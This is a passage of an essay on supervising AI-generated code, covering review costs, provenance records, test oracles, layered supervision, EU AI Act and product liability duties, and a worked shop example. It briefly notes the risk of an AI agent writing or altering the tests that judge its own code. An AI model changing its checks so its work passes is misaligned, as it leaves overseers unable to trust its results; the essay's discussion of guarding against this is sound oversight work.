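The order matters because a good answer late in the list can't make up for a bad one early in it. A shop can replace faulty sales terms with the old page in a minute, but forty customers who bought something that afternoon would still be entitled to whatever the faulty terms promised. If the shop began by asking how quickly it could withdraw the terms, it would wrongly decide that they were low-risk.

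Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that two costs determine how soon people can stop reading code: the cost of checking work that nobody has read, and the cost of undoing a failure that the checks miss. A rough calculation shows how much the second cost matters. Reading a change to find errors is worthwhile when

*c* < *p* × *d* × *L*,

where *c* is the cost of reading it, *p* is the probability that it contains a fault the checks missed, *d* is the probability that a reader would notice such a fault, and *L* is the loss before somebody undoes the damage. Suppose reading costs $50, one change in 200 contains a fault of this kind, and a reader would notice 30% of them. If a pricing mistake costs $500 before the shop restores yesterday's program, reading saves 0.005 × 0.3 × $500 = $0.75 on average. If a script that converts the customer database could destroy records worth $200,000,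 reading it saves $300.

No shop knows these probabilities well, but the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. Reading the pricing program would be worthwhile only if more than one change in ten had a fault that the checks missed and the reader caught. For the database script, one in 4,000 would be enough. The calculation covers only reading to find errors, not reading that people must do to change a text or because the text binds them.

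### Duties for regenerated artifacts

The specification and the oracle must both be legible. The shop's owner should be able to look up the discount rule and see which orders the oracle tests and what total it expects for each. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when AI writes both the code and its tests, the tests stop being independent evidence, and people have to check whether the tests capture what they meant. A person should therefore approve the expected results, and the agent that writes the program should not be able to change them. *SDAD* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) similarly separates the agents that write software from the authority to release it, and would keep human sign-off.

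Each release needs a provenance record. For the pricing program, the record might list version 41 of the specification, the model and its settings, version 17 of the oracle, the results, the reason for the change ("New York raised its rate") and the person who approved it. It should also include the program's hash, a short code, calculated from the file, that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one character.

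The hash also helps enforce the rule against hand edits, because the release system can reject any program whose hash is not in the record. An absolute ban would be unwise, since an engineer may have to stop a serious overcharge outside working hours. The shop could allow an emergency patch as long as somebody adds the decision to the specification before the next release.

A team should also regularly rebuild the program from scratch, without showing the generator the old code, even if no requirement has changed. This tests whether the specification is still sufficient while the people who could fill its gaps still work there. If the generator fills a particular gap differently in one rebuild out of ten, and the oracle or a comparison can detect the difference, twelve monthly rebuilds have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of revealing the gap. If the generator fills it the same way every time,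 rebuilding with that generator will never reveal it, so the team should sometimes use another company's model.

The team can leave the old program running and compare the rebuilt one with it on last month's orders, correcting the specification if necessary. The shop then keeps a program that has run for two years without a complaint, and still learns whether it could replace that program if it had to.

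Monitoring after release has to cover both crashes and results that customers would care about, such as the average tax on an order in each jurisdiction. An alert should go to a named person with the authority to restore the last good version.

### Duties for accumulating artifacts

Both an accumulating artifact and the reasons for its contents must be legible. People should record a reason when they make the change, near the line it explains. For example, if someone notes that a timeout is 17 seconds because the bank's server takes up to 15 seconds to respond, the next editor knows to check the server's response time before shortening the timeout.

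People also have to review changes, though not only to find errors. In a 2013 Microsoft study that Osmani cites, developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14% of the 570 classified comments were about defects. Other comments taught, shared context or suggested better approaches.

ezyang, in *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs*, gives an example from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. AI models often add needless checks to code, and a reviewer could easily have a model remove them. But their presence may mean that the person who submitted the code has not read it, or does not know a rule of the system that makes the checks unnecessary. The review then has to correct the person's understanding as well as the code. An AI reviewer can do a good deal of the defect-finding, but it can't make two colleagues agree about how their system should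 work unless they take part.

Finally, a named person must be able to explain the system. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly suggests some signs that understanding has slipped: no engineer can explain the flow of data in ten minutes, an incident review takes more than half an hour to establish what happened, or a new employee needs more than two weeks to become productive. These thresholds are rules of thumb, but the ten-minute explanation is a quick test, and a much better one than asking whether somebody approved each change, since the students who accepted an agent's edits had approved those too. A second person should also be able to pass it, because the first may leave.

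### When an artifact changes class

A regenerated program starts to accumulate when somebody makes a decision only in the program. The team can reverse this by copying the decision into the specification and generating the program again. If the team prefers to keep editing the program, it has to take on the other set of duties before the next edit. It can have a model rewrite the program clearly and run both versions through the oracle. It should then write down the reasons that people still remember, name an owner, and mark the old specification as out of date. Leaving the old specification unmarked is dangerous because agents tend to follow outdated text when they find it, as Xu and Wu's experiment showed.

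The same thing can happen to a team that has followed every rule. If the vendor withdraws the model and no replacement can generate a program that passes the oracle, the team has to maintain the last program that worked. Teams therefore have good reason to practice rebuilding the program with a second model, particularly when nobody can read the generated code.

Moving the other way is harder, since an old program usually contains decisions that nobody has written down. The team can proceed like this:

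1. Write a specification from the old program, its records and the people who know it.
2. Have a generator write a new program without seeing the old code.
3. Run both programs on real inputs, and have a person decide which is right for each kind of difference.
4. Add those decisions to the specification and the oracle, and repeat until no unexplained difference remains.
5. Keep the old program readable until the new one has handled rare events such as the annual accounts.

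Until then, the old program may be the only source for some decisions, so all the duties for accumulating artifacts apply to it. If the program stores data, the team also needs a plan to convert that data.

### Whether people should review code at all

McCarthy traces StrongDM's ban on code review to late 2024, when he says a new version of Claude 3.5 began to "compound correctness rather than error" on long tasks. SlopCodeBench is evidence against this as a general claim, since even the best later models failed most of its checkpoints. But it does not show that StrongDM's method fails, because StrongDM's agents can keep working until they satisfy the scenarios, whereas the benchmark's agents never saw its tests. The ban also has the practical merit that a team with weak checks has to improve them, because it can't fall back on reading the code.

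Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* argues that software should be auditable, with everything it does traceable to a responsible person. This is difficult when no person has looked at the code. A customer who asks how the software was built may learn that agents wrote it, other agents tested it and the satisfaction score passed a threshold. That answer is accurate but not very useful, because no industry standard defines a sufficient score and auditors have no method for judging one. The essay also objects that vendors still use the same warranty disclaimers as when people reviewed their code. The most serious risk it describes is that when such software fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

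A provenance record and a named owner would make somebody responsible without anyone having to read the code. Failures that no scenario covers are harder to address. Engineers can study the product's logs, experiment on it or ask a model, but they would be learning the code for the first time during an emergency.

Osmani takes a position between these two. He used to advise reviewing every line of generated code. He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who "owns the decision" to ship it, but that a human doesn't need to read every line carefully. He says he isn't neutral, because he helps build a coding tool.

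His evidence supports both halves of that view. At Anthropic, an AI reviewer checks nearly every pull request, and engineers mark fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms, not missed bugs. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before release and missed the rest. But people had let all of those bugs through, and they could hardly do better now by reading everything, because the typical Anthropic engineer merges about eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

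The O'Reilly essay lists changes that deserve a full reading, including those that control logins, permissions or the movement of money and those that destroy data. For less critical changes, engineers may inspect the design without reading every line. The essay proposes three questions for sorting changes: does the change directly control access, money or data integrity, could a bug stop the service for more than 15 minutes, and can the team reverse the change without manual work? It says a yes to any of these usually calls for full review, but it must mean a no to the third, since otherwise the changes that are easiest to undo would get the most reading. Its figures on rising failures come largely from companies that sell tools for software teams, so they are weak support for its rules.

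By the five questions, StrongDM's ban is defensible for a regenerated program with strong checks, if the company can withdraw the program before a mistake does lasting harm. StrongDM's own product is a difficult case because it manages access. If it gives the wrong person access to payroll data, restoring an earlier version won't undo the disclosure. A solver could rule out that failure without anyone reading the code, but hidden scenarios alone could miss it. The defenders of auditability are right that people must be able to examine whatever holds the decisions, but that doesn't require someone to read every line of every version. Osmani's rule is the best default of the three, although an owner who has to edit the code needs to know more about it than one who only decides whether to release it.

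### Layered supervision

Some teams already divide the work in roughly this way. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, a study from August 2026, interviewed five software practitioners. They also used a survey that 50 of about 100 invited alumni of a Swiss university had completed in late 2025. They found three layers of supervision:

- Specifications and instruction files guide the model before it writes anything.
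- Tests and other automatic checks block code that breaks a rule.
- People judge design, context and long-term maintenance.

A team may put the same convention in the first two layers. If the model doesn't follow the instruction file, an automatic check still catches the violation.

One interviewee, a software architect, estimated that manually reviewing a program took three to four times as long as generating it, and that two thirds of the team's time went into refining specifications. Another manager described a project in which AI-written changes built up for months without enough review. The team eventually had to discard and rewrite a substantial feature. The manager thought they might have noticed the problem earlier without AI, because they would not have produced so much code.

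The study's most useful idea is "operational explainability," which means people can diagnose the system and reconstruct what it did when they need to, even though they haven't understood every line. The architect added that the required level depends on the stakes. It may be fine if nobody understands the code of a short-lived prototype, but somebody must understand every statement of a database migration.

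Five interviews can show that these practices exist, but not how common they are or whether they prevent failures. The interviewee who described operational explainability later became a co-author of the study, although Stolze and Strässle report that they had settled the themes before then. The survey is also small, with 50 respondents from one alumni network. Still, 23 reported only informal arrangements or no monitoring of AI use, and 8 said that responsibility for AI-assisted code had become more diffuse. Naming an owner for that code would be a good first step for those 8.

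### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also remain aware of "automation bias," the tendency to rely on the output automatically. *Article 13* adds a duty to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear." Where relevant, these must explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs, but neither article requires anyone to read code.

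These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered by EU product safety laws, such as some medical devices. Systems already on the market by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterward, so regenerating an old system with a new design could bring it under the Act.

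Both articles apply to AI systems in use, but not to everything those systems write. For example, a pricing program that only applies fixed rules is probably not an AI system under the Act, even if a model wrote it.

A separate set of transparency duties has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must make its output detectable by machine as AI-generated, and those with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists source code among the exceptions. The law firm William Fry expects this exception to cover comments inside the code but not separate documentation.

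Anyone who professionally publishes AI-written text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must label it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. This rule would apply if the shop had a model write a public warning that a coffee machine can overheat. The European Commission counts a review only if somebody with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The same definition of review is sensible for contracts and policies, including those that need no label.

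Product liability law gives companies a stronger reason to keep good records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and covers products that come onto the market after December 8, 2026. Suppose the shop sells a coffee machine under its own name, which makes it the manufacturer in law, and replaces the machine's software every month. One version overheats the water and burns a customer. Her claim could go as follows:

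1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the shop to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The court may require the shop to present this in an "easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate.
2. If the shop fails to disclose that evidence, the court presumes that the machine was defective. It also does so if she shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the burn.
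3. If technical complexity makes the defect or its link to the burn excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes whichever she cannot prove, provided that she shows it is likely.
4. The shop may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive does not require legible code, but a shop that can't explain its software will struggle at the last step. If the defect came from a software update under the shop's control, the shop can't avoid liability by showing that the machine was safe when it left the store. It also can't exclude its liability by contract, so the disclaimers that Stanford Law School criticizes would not defeat the customer's claim.

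The shop should keep every version it releases, along with its provenance record, until nobody can bring a claim about that version. An injured person generally has up to ten years to bring a claim, and if the shop generates an old version again, the result may differ from the one that burned the customer.

The directive covers injuries, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of personal data files such as family photos. It would not help a customer whose only loss was an overcharge of a few cents, or a company whose business records StrongDM's software had exposed.

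### One shop's artifacts

The five questions give different duties for five things a model might write or change for the same shop. The sales terms are the shop's promises to its customers, and the refund policy covers how staff should keep those promises and when they may be more generous.

| Artifact | Class | What people must be able to read | Other duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing code | Regenerated | The specification and the expected results of the tests | Provenance record, no hand edits, monthly rebuilds, alerts for unusual totals |
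| Customer database | Accumulating | Its structure, the meaning of each field, the reasons for changes, and every conversion script | Review of changes, a tested backup before each conversion, a named owner |
| Network rules | Regenerated from a template | The template, a list of who can reach what, and the logging settings in force | Provenance record, no hand edits, regular rebuilds, solver checks for access gained or lost, alerts, the last good version at hand |
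| Sales terms | Regenerated as drafts, fixed once a customer accepts them | Every version that still binds the shop, in plain language | A full reading before publication, dated copies, notice of changes |
| Refund policy | Accumulating | The current text, the reasons for it and earlier versions | Review of each change, a named manager who can explain it |

Suppose the shop decides to accept returns for 45 days instead of 30, starting with orders placed on January 1. The manager edits the refund policy and records the reason: many holiday gifts came back too late. A model drafts new sales terms. The owner reads them in full and keeps a copy of the old ones, because they still apply to December's orders.

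One customer ordered a grinder on December 28 and another on January 2, and each asks to return the grinder after 39 days. The shop may refuse the first return but must accept the second. To tell such orders apart, the shop adds a return deadline to each order in its database, and a model writes a script to fill in the deadlines for existing orders. If the script gave every order 45 days, the shop would pay for returns it had never agreed to accept, and if it gave every order 30, the shop would break its promise to the January customer. An engineer reads the script and tries it on a copy of the database that includes both orders.

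The pricing code also calculates refunds, so the owner adds the new rule to its specification and both orders to its oracle. A model then regenerates the program, and nobody reads it.

The refund program also has to read the deadlines, so the model proposes a change to the template for the network rules. The solver reports that the change would let every device on the shop's guest Wi-Fi read customer records. The owner can reject the change based on that sentence, without looking at the rules.
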